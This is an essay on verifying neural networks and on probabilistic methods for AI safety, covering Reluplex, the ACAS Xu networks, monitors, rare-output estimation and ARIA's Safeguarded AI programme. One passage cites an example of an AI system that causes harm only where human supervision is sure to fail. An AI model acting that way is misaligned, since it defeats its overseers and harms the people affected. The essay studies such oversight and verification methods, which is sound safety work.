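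Verifiers usually model an uncertain environment by letting it do anything that a few constraints don't exclude. This works for a device driver, which interacts with the rest of the computer through a well-defined interface. In rush-hour traffic, nobody can list all the variables that matter, and if the model lets other drivers do almost anything, the verifier would report one crash after another that no car could avoid. Seshia and colleagues propose that designers work out which assumptions are sufficient for safety, and that the car check them while driving. For the emergency brake, one such assumption is the braking rate. A car that compares the deceleration it requests with the deceleration it gets could detect ice and slow down in advance.

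The property is hard to specify because no one can define in logic which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Seshia and colleagues recommend that engineers instead specify the behaviour of the whole car, such as keeping a minimum distance from other objects, and leave the vision network without an exact specification. This is the most useful advice in the paper, and the requirement $\Box\,(d > 5)$ in Cleaveland and colleagues' braking study follows the same pattern. The advice helps much less with a chatbot, because nobody has found a measure of harm in an answer comparable to distance in metres.

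To model the system itself, engineers normally simplify its source code until a verification tool can handle it. A neural network has thousands of parameters, which seemed a challenging number in 2017, and may change whenever new data arrive. The paper suggests replacing the network with a simpler model that includes uncertainty about the network's behaviour, for example by giving probabilities as ranges. Cleaveland and colleagues' table of detection rates, published eight years later, is a model of this kind.

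Formal methods also owe much of their success to fast solvers, which mostly answer yes-or-no questions. Engineers of AI systems often need a number, such as the probability of a collision or the distance by which a car avoided one. They could also use solvers to generate training data, but for that they need whole sets of realistic images rather than a single strange one that fools the network.

Finally, Seshia and colleagues want engineers to build systems that are correct from the start, as Fisher and colleagues also advised after HACMS. Chip designers have a theory for combining verified parts into a verified whole, but none existed for systems in which some parts have learned their behaviour.

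The Berkeley group then worked on its own list of challenges, publishing at both verification and computer-vision conferences. On its project site, Berkeley LearnVerify, the group arranges the later papers by challenge and notes that even simple abstractions of a network "can help a great deal". One paper applies this idea to an emergency brake. The researchers analyse the car twice, once with a perfect vision network and once with a network that is always wrong. The network makes no difference in situations where the car stops safely even with the bad network or crashes even with the perfect one, so the researchers search for misclassified images only in the remaining situations. The search can't prove that the car is safe, but it finds dangerous errors without wasting time on harmless ones.

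### Proving a bound on a very small network

Other laboratories tried to verify the network itself. Most of their early work concerned networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Take a network with two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and the output

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2).$$

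Suppose an engineer wants to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which tracks the smallest and largest value each quantity can take. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU returns a value between 0 and 1, as does the second. Adding the upper limits gives $y \le 2$, which is too weak to prove or disprove the claim.

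The bound is too high because interval arithmetic forgets that both terms contain $x_2$. The first ReLU can only reach 1 when $x_2$ is 0, and the second only when $x_2$ is 1. A more careful method splits the problem by what the first ReLU does:

- If $x_1 \ge x_2$, it passes its input on, and $y = (x_1 - x_2) + x_2 = x_1$.
- If $x_1 < x_2$, it returns zero, and $y = x_2$.

So $y = \max(x_1, x_2)$, which is at most 1, and the claim is true. The second ReLU needs no split because its input is never negative.

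Splitting can double the number of cases for each ReLU whose input can have either sign, so 300 such ReLUs could produce $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$.

Much of the later progress came from methods between these two. For $z$ between −1 and 1, the graph of $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ never rises above the straight line $(z+1)/2$. Using the line in place of the first ReLU gives

$$y \le \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + x_2 = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + 1}{2} \le 1.5.$$

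This proves the engineer's claim without splitting, because the formula retains $x_2$. The bound $y \le 1.2$ is also true, but the engineer would have to split to prove it. A good verifier uses bounds that are quick to compute wherever they are tight enough, and splits only where they are not.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and three colleagues at Stanford presented Reluplex, an SMT solver for ReLU networks. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex first looks for a solution that satisfies the linear parts of the network, ignoring whether each ReLU's output fits its input. It then repairs the ReLUs that don't fit, one at a time, and splits on a ReLU only when repeated repairs fail, so in practice it can often avoid splitting on most of them. The Stanford group also proved that verifying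 properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

They tested Reluplex on networks for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. The original system looked up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes, too large for many aircraft computers, so engineers had trained 45 small networks to approximate the table. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, 300 ReLUs in six layers, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. One property they checked requires that a network not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and coming nearer. Reluplex proved several such properties and found an input that violated another, though some proofs took many hours and others ran out of time.

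The networks became a standard test case. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop that Rajeev Alur organized for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), still describes them as a popular benchmark. Reluplex's successor, Marabou, is still in use. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 46 studies, and the five that apply SMT solving to ordinary deep networks all use or extend Marabou. In one of the five, researchers flip single bits in a network's stored weights, as cosmic radiation can, to learn which flips make the network violate a safety property.

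But these properties concern one piece of advice at a time, and ACAS Xu is meant to prevent collisions over a whole encounter. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed an early version of the networks together with the motion of both aircraft. They found encounters that ended in a collision, even though they assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight ahead. Five years of proofs about the separate networks had not revealed these failures, and the finding is probably the best evidence for Seshia and colleagues' recommendation to specify the whole system.

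### The competition and the gap to language models

Since 2020, developers of these tools have competed annually in VNN-COMP. Each tool gets a network and a property to check, usually within a few minutes, and scores points for a proof or a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025. It uses straight-line bounds like the one above, adjusts the lines to tighten the bounds, and splits ReLUs if the bounds are still too loose. Most of the calculation runs on graphics processors, the same hardware that trains networks. α,β-CROWN therefore depends on machine-learning engineering as much as on logic, and several of its developers come from machine learning.

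An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. The competition has included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million, or about 10,000 times as many. Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion, or about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16.

Parameter counts are only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. The number of units that remain uncertain matters more, and it depends on how large a region of inputs the proof has to cover. The competition's queries for VGG-16 allow only tiny changes to a picture, so most of its units stay predictable. Language models also multiply and exponentiate uncertain quantities, which is harder to bound than a ReLU. According to *Science of Safe AI*, it is "difficult to achieve strong bounds for LLMs in practice".

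Closing the size gap would still leave the problem of choosing which property to prove. The usual property in this field is local robustness, meaning that the network's output stays the same when every pixel changes by no more than a small amount. The workshop's participants noted that real disturbances are more like rain, fog or a modified road scene. For text, a comparable property might be that a model's answer doesn't change when a user replaces some words with synonyms. A proof of that would be welcome, but it would reveal little about whether the answer was harmful. Faster solvers don't help with choosing the property, and I expect this problem to outlast the problem of size.

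### Public money for verified learning systems

Governments soon gave this work more money than the Future of Life Institute did. DARPA, which had paid for the verified helicopter, started its Assured Autonomy programme in 2017. The programme aimed to keep checking the safety of vehicles with learned components after deployment, when they might meet conditions their training had not covered. In Belgium, a KU Leuven project had about €2.6 million from 2018 to 2021 to study the common foundations of verification and machine learning, because automated verification still applied only to software without AI.

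The NSF supported some of this research through grants to individual professors. Pavithra Prabhakar of Kansas State University received $450,000 over three years to verify neural networks that control physical systems, according to K-State Today's *Pavithra Prabhakar funded by NSF for research on artificial intelligence-based cyber-physical systems* (2020). Bak won an NSF award for early-career researchers after he and Tran had found the ACAS Xu collisions. In the award's abstract, *CAREER*, Bak points out that a controller with superior performance 99.9% of the time may still be unacceptable in a physical system. At that rate, a controller that makes ten decisions a second could make a bad one about every 100 seconds.

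In 2023, the NSF opened a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with Open Philanthropy and its partner Good Ventures. It funded research on rigorous ways to make autonomous systems safe when they contain learning algorithms. The first round provided $10.9 million, more than all the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants combined, and a second call followed in 2024. Most of the researchers selected came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods, according to *Science of Safe AI*.

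The NSF then had to bring in specialists in machine-learning theory and language models, whom the organizers invited to join the programme's own researchers at a workshop in February 2025. Vardi, whose 2015 grant had been for the summit on jobs, gave a talk on verifying systems with learned components. The list of participants includes dozens of university researchers, several NSF officials and two people from companies, IBM and Galois, but no one from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The report explains that safety is hard to turn into revenue and therefore matters less to industry, which makes it a good subject for publicly funded academics. Fisher had told MIRI much the same about security. The explanation is plausible, but it also means that verification researchers had little contact through this programme with the developers of the largest models.

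### Proofs, probabilities and monitors

The workshop's participants found a serious drawback in every available kind of assurance. A worst-case proof covers rare events but works only for limited networks and needs assumptions about the environment. Engineers can make such a proof easier by assuming more disturbances than are possible, but the resulting system may be so cautious that it is less safe, such as a car that brakes for every shadow.

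Probabilistic guarantees suit larger systems better, but they depend on the distribution of inputs, which may change after deployment. They are also hard to combine with proofs about ordinary software. A proof about a braking controller might assume that the distance it receives is always correct, when the camera supplying that distance can only be guaranteed to be correct 99% of the time.

Monitoring a system in use avoids some of these problems, but the monitor often has no right answer to check against either. Monitoring works best where a simple backup exists. Newcomb and Ochoa describe a collision-avoidance system in which a neural network proposes a flight plan and a monitor checks it and can switch to a safe alternative. Its developers generated the switching logic from a formal specification, with a proof for each step. This is the simplex architecture that Fisher recommended to MIRI,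 now with a neural network as the untrusted part.

Newcomb and Ochoa reviewed the state of the field as of mid-2025, keeping 46 of the 916 papers their searches returned. These studies concentrate on small and medium-sized networks, and many use narrow benchmarks without real-world trials. Nearly all apply verification only after training, so a failed proof rarely leads to a better network. Only one study deals with chatbots. It uses a monitor to check whether a conversation follows a prescribed protocol, but the monitor relies on the chatbot to turn each request into structured data first, which many language models don't do.

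The review probably makes the field look weaker than it is. Newcomb and Ochoa left out preprints and searched four digital libraries that don't carry the proceedings of NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine-learning conferences that publish much of the work on fast verifiers. The review is more convincing when it reports that combining advanced machine learning with formal techniques takes "steep technical expertise" and that few of the tools fit into the software machine-learning engineers use every day. Some tools also need a person to choose settings by hand, which is easy to get wrong. A company that wants to verify even a small network will therefore usually need both a specialist to run the tool and someone who understands how the network was trained.

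## Probabilistic programming and its route into safety research, from 2013

Proofs about systems with cameras and other sensors rest on assumptions that sometimes fail, so someone has to estimate how often they fail and whether they tend to fail together. Probabilistic programmers have tools for this. A few of these programmers moved into AI safety from 2015 onward, although the government programme that supported some of their tools had a different purpose.

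### A model written as a program

The programmer first writes a program that simulates how the real data might have come about, including causes that no one can observe directly. The programmer then conditions on the real observations, which means keeping only the simulated cases that agree with them. An inference algorithm computes how probable each possible cause is among the remaining cases, a result statisticians call the posterior.

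In his lecture slides *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning*, Staton asks how likely a candidate is to win if they lead a poll of 100 voters by 51 to 49. His program draws the candidate's true share of the vote at random between 0 and 1, then simulates 100 voters who each support the candidate with that probability. A computer runs the program millions of times, discards every run that doesn't match the poll, and finds the fraction of the remaining runs in which the true share is above one half, which is 0.58. To allow for voters who lie to pollsters, the programmer would add a line or two and run the same algorithm again.

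A similar program can describe a car with two sensors looking for an obstacle:

```
fog    = flip(0.1)
p_miss = 0.5 if fog else 0.05
first  = flip(p_miss)
second = flip(p_miss)
```

Here `flip(0.1)` is true one time in ten. Each sensor misses the obstacle with probability 0.05 in clear air and 0.5 in fog. Of 10,000 obstacles, the car meets 1,000 in fog and 9,000 in clear air, so a single sensor misses 500 + 450 = 950 of them, or 9.5%. An engineer who knows only this figure and treats the sensors as independent expects both to miss 0.9% of obstacles (0.095 × 0.095). In the program, both miss a quarter of the 1,000 obstacles in fog and 0.25% of the other 9,000. That is about 272 obstacles, or 2.7%, three times as many as the engineer expected.

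A third sensor of the same kind makes the mistake worse. If the sensors failed independently, all three would miss 0.09% of obstacles, but with fog as a shared cause they miss 1.26%, about 15 times as many.

The program also works backwards, from observations to their likely causes. Suppose radar shows an obstacle that the first sensor missed. Conditioning on that miss raises the probability of fog from 10% to 53%, and the probability that the second sensor misses too from 9.5% to 29%. If both miss, the probability of fog is 92%, which is a good reason to slow the car down.

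Four lines of arithmetic don't require a special language, and a team that counted joint misses in mixed weather would also get 2.7%. The skill becomes useful when joint failures are too rare to count or have dozens of possible causes.

### Why inference fails on large models

Staton's method, rejection sampling, discards most of its runs. In his poll example, every result from 0 to 100 votes is equally likely in advance, so only about one run in 101 matches the poll. With ten such polls in unrelated districts, about one run in $10^{20}$ would match them all. For the fog program, a computer can instead list all eight combinations of its three coin flips and get an exact answer. But each additional yes-or-no cause doubles the list, and 40 causes give about a trillion combinations.

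Practical systems therefore approximate. Stanford University's *Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (2019) describes the main methods and their limits:

- Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) starts from one guess about the hidden causes and keeps proposing changes, which it accepts more often when they explain the data better. Simple versions rerun the whole program for every proposal. The Stanford researchers stored intermediate results and made proposals 20 to 100 times faster on several common models.
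- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a form of MCMC that uses gradients to choose better changes. It needs quantities that vary smoothly, so it can't switch fog on or off by itself.
- Sequential Monte Carlo runs many copies of the program side by side, drops those that fit the data badly so far and duplicates the others. It often needs a very large number of copies.
- Variational inference picks a simpler family of distributions and adjusts it until it is as close as possible to the posterior. This is usually faster, but a common choice of family treats the hidden causes as independent, which can bring back the kind of error that the fog variable removed.

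Even variational inference was too slow for the Stanford researchers when run separately on each data point, so they turned to amortized inference, in which a neural network learns from past inferences to predict the result for new data. The predictions are fast, but their quality depends on the trained network.

None of this gives a reliable posterior over the weights of a language model with a trillion parameters. A basic MCMC method would have to run the model over its training data again for every proposed change to the weights. Variational methods can handle more parameters, but only by assuming a simple shape for the posterior, and nobody can compute the true posterior at that size to check the assumption. Probabilistic programmers who work on large models therefore mostly reason about the model's inputs and outputs rather than its weights.

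### DARPA's programme and the inference of preferences

In March 2013, DARPA started a programme called Probabilistic Programming for Advancing Machine Learning (PPAML). Its first manager was Kathleen Fisher, who also managed the programme that produced the verified helicopter. Fisher wanted to do for machine learning what high-level languages had done for software 50 years earlier, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *DARPA Envisions the Future of Machine Learning* (2013).

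DARPA's *Probabilistic Programming for Advancing Machine Learning* listed five objectives for the programme, including shorter code, lower costs and less need for expertise, but not safety. DARPA planned 46 months of work. One contractor, Charles River Analytics, received over $5.7 million, nearly as much as the Future of Life Institute's whole 2015 round of grants.

DARPA funded Noah Goodman's group at Stanford, which developed WebPPL, a probabilistic language embedded in JavaScript. Its co-creator Andreas Stuhlmüller had a doctorate in cognitive science from MIT. Owain Evans of Oxford taught at DARPA's 2014 summer school on probabilistic programming, according to his curriculum vitae (Evans, 2020). In 2015, Stuhlmüller and Evans won a $227,212 grant to work on a safety problem (Future of Life Institute, *Inferring Human Values*), slightly more than André Platzer received for verifying cyber-physical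 systems.

An AI system meant to serve people has to learn what they want, and their choices are one source of evidence. But people often choose badly by their own standards. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day but wants to quit. A system that treats every choice as roughly optimal would conclude that this person values smoking and probably supply cigarettes.

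Evans and colleagues wrote the person's decision-making as a program. The simulated person takes an action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha\,\mathrm{EU}(a)}$, where $\mathrm{EU}(a)$ is the action's expected utility and $\alpha$ sets how reliably the person picks the best option. The program can also give the person false beliefs, such as that a closed restaurant is open, and a weakness for immediate rewards. It models this weakness by dividing the value of a reward that arrives after a delay $d$ by $1 + kd$. With $k = 1$ and $d$ in days, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 to the person, who takes $100 today instead. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110, then prefers the $100 when the 30th day arrives.

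The inference algorithm works backwards from a person's choices to the preferences, beliefs and weaknesses that would explain them. In one test, a person ends up at a doughnut shop on two outings and at a vegetarian café on one. A model without temptation infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. A model that includes temptation assigns a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café but sometimes being tempted by a doughnut shop on the way. In a separate experiment, 120 subjects also favoured explanations in which people gave in to temptation or avoided it.

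A probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than even, though that may be the right degree of confidence after three meals. The method's main weakness is that it can find only the explanations its programmers included. It also ran on a small grid of streets, where a computer could enumerate every possibility. Inferring what a whole population wants from years of behaviour would take a much more complex program and far more computation.

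Stuhlmüller then founded Ought, a nonprofit that studied factored cognition, in which people or AI systems answer a hard question by dividing it into easier ones. The Future of Life Institute also funded this work, granting him and Evans $225,000 in 2018. He now runs Elicit, whose software helps researchers synthesize evidence, mainly in the life sciences, according to the Foresight Institute's *Andreas Stuhlmüller*. Probabilistic programming led him into AI safety, but Ought's research was no longer about probabilistic languages. Other specialists whom an institute recruits from this field may also choose different problems once they arrive.

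### Company closures and present employers

Two large companies built probabilistic programming teams and then closed them. Goodman's group worked with Uber AI Labs on Pyro, a language based on the machine-learning library PyTorch, and Uber released it in October 2017. Fortune (2020) reported that Uber shut the laboratory in May 2020, after the pandemic had cut its ride business by 80% in a month. Uber's former chief scientist, Zoubin Ghahramani, joined Google Brain's leadership that September, according to Synced's *Ex Uber AI Chief Scientist Zoubin Ghahramani Joins Google Brain Leadership Team* (2020). Pyro survived because Uber had handed it to a foundation for open-source software.

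Meta's team belonged to a division called Probability, which had 50 members besides its managers, according to VentureBeat's *Meta layoffs hit entire ML research team focused on infrastructure*. The team built a language called Bean Machine and applied probabilistic models to practical problems. One model estimated which of two disagreeing content reviewers was more likely to be right, so that Meta didn't have to pay a third to decide. The team also worked on finding the faulty router in a data centre from the pattern of lost data, which takes much the same reasoning as inferring fog from missed obstacles.

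Meta laid off the whole division in November 2022. Lippert (2022), who worked on Bean Machine's compiler, wrote in *a long expected update* that the team's models saved millions of dollars a year more than they cost. He explained that a team that reduces other teams' costs is "not on anyone's critical path". This is believable, although he had just lost his job and was angry about it. Reliability specialists in a company are in a similar position, since other people's products depend on their work only when something goes wrong. Most of Lippert's colleagues found new jobs within weeks, so a safety institute that wanted them would have had to act quickly.

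Universities and nonprofits now employ many of the field's researchers. LAFI (2026), the programme of a January workshop on languages for inference, lists people from Yale, Northeastern, Oxford, Cambridge, Edinburgh and the French institute Inria. Basis, a nonprofit, gave the opening "industry talk". Eli Bingham, a co-creator of Pyro who used to work at Uber, helped found Basis and also works at the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre. In a recruiting message, Basis' *[Jobs] At NeurIPS?*, the nonprofit asked for experience in probabilistic machine learning, causal inference, programming languages and compiler design. Some of the academics also receive money for safety work, including ARIA's grants for the mathematics of probabilistic languages.

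### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, lists three areas where it wants help from probabilistic methods. It has offered funding for them through a call named the Alignment Project. The most concrete area is low-probability estimation. AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* gives the example of an AI system that tries to cause harm only in the rare cases where human supervision is sure to fail. An ordinary test would almost never include such a case.

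Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, turned this into a problem with a measurable answer. Given a model $M$, a precisely described distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and an unwanted property $C$ of the output, the task is to estimate

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,]$$

when it is too small for random sampling. They used three small language models with one, two and four layers. The unwanted output was a single chosen token, which is a word or a fragment of one. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code, and selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method then got only 65,536 runs. Plain sampling would almost always return zero.

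Two of their four methods use importance sampling, which makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. In the fog example, an engineer could simulate fog in half of all runs instead of a tenth. Each foggy run then counts for 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each clear run for 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The estimated rate of joint misses is

$$0.5 \times 0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.0025 \times 1.8 = 0.02725,$$

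which is the same 2.7%, but with many more joint misses to learn from. Wu and Hilton's simpler version makes an input token more likely if it tends to raise the model's score for the target token. The other uses MCMC to walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, and so can find combinations that work only together.

Their other two methods extrapolate from random inputs instead of searching for one that produces the target. One fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the model's internal activations on the random inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

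Both importance sampling methods gave better estimates than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, and the bell curve was barely better than always guessing the best constant. The simpler importance sampler did better on the smaller models and the MCMC version did better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there. Wu and Hilton still consider the less accurate approach promising, since importance sampling fails whenever nobody can find a triggering input. An extreme case is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

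Quadratic Logit Decomposition treats the two parts as independent, although uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this mainly leads the method to overestimate the probability of rare events. They also criticized how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. The score is undefined for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

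Parulekar and Liu's own method splits one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. For example, a probability of one in a billion can be split into nine steps of one in ten. At each step, the algorithm keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target and makes varied copies of them. The method did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models when underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, and the two nearly tied on the two-layer model.

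The ranking of the methods can reverse when underestimates are penalized much more than overestimates. Wu and Hilton's score is $p/q - \ln(p/q) - 1$, where $p$ is the true probability and $q$ the estimate. An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets 1.4. A safety auditor may well prefer the method that errs on the high side.

These experiments are far removed from AISI's concern. The largest model has four layers, the input tokens are independent of one another, and a developer who feared a single token could block it. The behaviour that worries safety researchers unfolds over many steps, often with outside tools. Wu and Hilton used the inference algorithms behind languages such as WebPPL and Pyro, though they wrote no probabilistic programs of that kind. Someone who has spent years working out why those algorithms fail would be well prepared for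 this work.

### Stated uncertainty and proofs with probabilities

AISI's second area is Scientist AI, a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that explains the world and reports how uncertain its explanations are, instead of pursuing goals. One of its main tools is the GFlowNet, a neural network trained to propose explanations in proportion to their scores. If two explanations score 3 and 1, ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on the first, while a perfectly trained GFlowNet proposes the first 75% of the time and the second 25%, so a user can see that the matter isn't settled. But for large problems, nobody knows how to check efficiently whether a GFlowNet has reached the right proportions, because the correct distribution is too hard to sample from. The uncertainty a system reports could therefore be wrong.

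AISI's third area combines logic with probability, where probabilistic programmers and verification researchers can help each other most. A simple form of such reasoning needs no new theory. Suppose a proof of safety relies on ten assumptions, each of which holds with a probability of at least 99%. The chances of failure add up to at most 10%, so the conclusion holds with a probability of at least 90%, even if the assumptions tend to fail together. This bound is valid but often too loose to be useful, and modelling the shared causes of failure can tighten it.

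Morettin works on a more general technique, weighted model integration, in the EU-funded project *Probabilistic formal verification of AI/ML systems*. A conventional verifier checks whether any input in a region breaks a rule, while weighted model integration computes how probable such inputs are. The small network with two inputs between 0 and 1 outputs the larger input, so a conventional verifier would report that the output can exceed 0.9. If each input is uniformly distributed, the probability of this is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$ when the inputs are independent and 0.10 when they are always equal. Morettin gives the example of a bank that wants to show that its lending model doesn't discriminate against any group, given a model of the population. The proof is only as reliable as that population model, which a probabilistic programmer would build.

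### Probabilistic programs and calibrated networks

A machine-learning engineer could object that neural networks can output probabilities too. A network is calibrated if events it assigns a 90% probability happen 90% of the time, and engineers can improve calibration using held-out data, without writing a model of the world by hand.

Calibration, however, is measured as an average over many cases. A network that assigns a 9.5% chance of a miss to each sensor, whatever the weather, is perfectly calibrated for the mix of weather in the example, but multiplying the two sensors' probabilities still gives a joint rate that is three times too low. The network has no separate setting for the weather, so if the car moves to a coast with fog 40% of the time, the network needs new data from there. In the probabilistic program, the programmer can change 0.1 to 0.4 and find that joint misses rise to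 about 10%.

This comparison slightly understates what a network can do. An engineer could train one on joint misses, with visibility among its inputs, and it would learn the effect of fog without anyone writing it down. It might also learn the effects of low sun or a dirty lens, which the four-line program leaves out. A probabilistic program is most useful where people understand the main causes but have little data on the failures, as with sensors in bad weather. A hand-written model is much less useful for a language model's behaviour, where no one can list the causes.

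The field has already moved towards neural networks. Goodman's group found it very hard to make large numerical calculations fast in WebPPL's JavaScript and built Pyro on PyTorch instead. Other researchers put a language model inside a probabilistic program. In an example from Staton, the model must continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. If the software only blocks tokens that immediately break the rule, the model may start with "mortg", which is allowed but can't become "mortgage". Sequential Monte Carlo can recover from such dead ends because it runs many continuations side by side, drops those that break the rule and copies the others. A rule against harmful advice is harder to program than one about word length.

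*Probabilistic Computation Project* (ProbComp, 2026) responds directly to the criticism that hand-written models don't scale. In the group's systems, engineers write only part of the code, and the rest is learned from data or synthesized from natural language. The group claims that these programs can still report what is known, what isn't and why. This approach could remove much of the manual work, but it gives up some of the original advantage, because engineers understand a model they wrote better than one that software wrote. Someone still has to read the generated program and notice if it omits a relevant factor, such as fog.

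## ARIA's grants to mathematicians and verification researchers, 2024 to 2025

If AI systems write the models that a safety argument depends on, people need to be able to read those models and software needs to be able to check them. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government-sponsored research funder, backed a programme on this problem, Safeguarded AI, with £59 million. Its first director, David Dalrymple, is a software engineer who helped invent the cryptocurrency Filecoin. He wanted AI systems to help write mathematical models of things like power grids, experts to audit the models, and a proof checker to decide whether another AI system may act. He needed mathematicians and verification researchers for this, and ARIA recruited them with grants that let them keep their jobs.

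### World model, safety specification and verifier

Dalrymple thought that testing would not be reliable enough for future AI systems, which may find and exploit situations that no human has experienced. He also saw that few AI researchers were working on an alternative. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) reported that fewer than 0.4% of papers at the top AI conferences mention keywords related to mathematical proof or similar methods. A keyword count is a crude measure, but a share that small leaves little doubt that few researchers work on these methods.

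In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding document, Dalrymple (2024) criticises the usual test of a language model, in which evaluators ask a fixed set of questions and estimate how often the answers are unsafe. But users can phrase a request in a way the evaluators never tried, or connect the model to a program that calls it repeatedly. Dalrymple wanted an upper bound on the probability of harm that holds for every starting condition in an infinite family, like the margin argument for the emergency brake.

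In May 2024, he and his co-authors named this approach guaranteed safe AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Several of them had worked on verifying AI for years, including Seshia, Wing and Clark Barrett, one of the developers of Reluplex. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Wing's formula $E, M \models P$ contains the same elements, with the world model as $E$. The approach is ambitious because $E$ may have to cover physical processes and human behaviour, and $P$ may be a limit on a probability.

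Dalrymple gives an example of such a specification. Slightly simplified, it requires that

$$\Pr_{\omega}\big[\text{someone is harmed under the AI, but not if the AI does nothing}\big] < 10^{-4},$$

where $\omega$ stands for everything the world model leaves to chance. If a storm would have cut off a patient's electricity anyway, the patient doesn't count against the AI system. If the system itself switches off the patient's street, the patient does.

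The formula still needs care. If doing nothing in a control room leads to a general blackout, nearly everyone a bad decision could harm would have suffered from the blackout too, so almost any decision would pass. The engineers would do better to compare the AI system with the present operators. They also have to choose the period the limit covers. A limit of one in 10,000 per year is strict, but the same limit per hour allows a 58% chance of at least one such harm in a year, if the hours are independent. Dalrymple offered the formula only as an illustration, and both problems are easy to fix once noticed.

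The gatekeeper is the software that enforces the specification. *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a later ARIA call for proposals, says the gatekeeper should reject any action or plan whose probability of violating the specification may exceed a set threshold. A backup controller with stronger guarantees then takes over, as in the simplex architecture that Kathleen Fisher had recommended to MIRI.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs, doubts that the verifier can perform its role. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he said that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Many tools also treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers, which in his view makes their conclusions irrelevant to the software that runs. Because of rounding, a computer using the usual number format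 gets slightly more than 0.3 when it adds 0.1 and 0.2.

Dalrymple's plan, which he published several months before the talk, avoids the first difficulty. The largest model proposes a smaller controller along with a proof, and the checker examines those without analysing the large model. He also listed a "stretch goal" to address rounding errors, a compiler that turns a verified network into a program that almost certainly computes the same function. The plan works for tasks that a small controller can handle, such as running a pump, but it doesn't help with tasks that need the large model itself, such as conversation with a chatbot.

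The three parts also determine which specialists the programme needs:

- For the world model, it needs people who know the grid or the supply chain in question, applied mathematicians to describe how it changes over time, and probabilistic programmers to describe the uncertainty. It also needs mathematicians who can connect models from different fields. A lockdown changes the demand for electricity, for example, so a model of an epidemic may have to feed into a model of the grid.
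- For the safety specification, it needs logicians and safety engineers, and also social scientists, because someone has to settle how much risk the affected people accept.
- For the verifier, it needs proof engineers, researchers in neural network verification, and control theorists.

Machine-learning engineers are still necessary to train the controllers and the AI systems that search for proofs.

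### Twenty-two theory projects

ARIA published its call for theorists, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), on 11 April 2024. Individuals could apply, as well as universities and research institutes. Innovate UK KTN's notice advertising the call, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, listed a budget of up to £3.5 million for the first year and an expected 10 to 16 awards. ARIA funded 22 projects.

University researchers lead 16 of the projects on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list. Thirteen of the 16 are based mainly at British universities, including three at Oxford. Tallinn University of Technology has two and the University of Pisa has one. Small research institutes run three more projects, a company called Hashberg runs one, and independent researchers run two. The list names almost 60 people in all. A few are on two teams, such as Matteo Capucci, an independent researcher who leads one project and helps with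 another.

The University of Oxford's *ARIA-funded research projects set to facilitate advancements in AI* lists grants of £682,000 to Sam Staton, £234,000 to Alessandro Abate and £85,000 to Nobuko Yoshida. Staton's grant is several times what the Future of Life Institute paid André Platzer in 2015, and it supports him and eight other team members. A grant of that size can keep much of a research group busy for a year or more.

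The projects fall into four groups by the main tool they use, though several could go in more than one:

| Main tool | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
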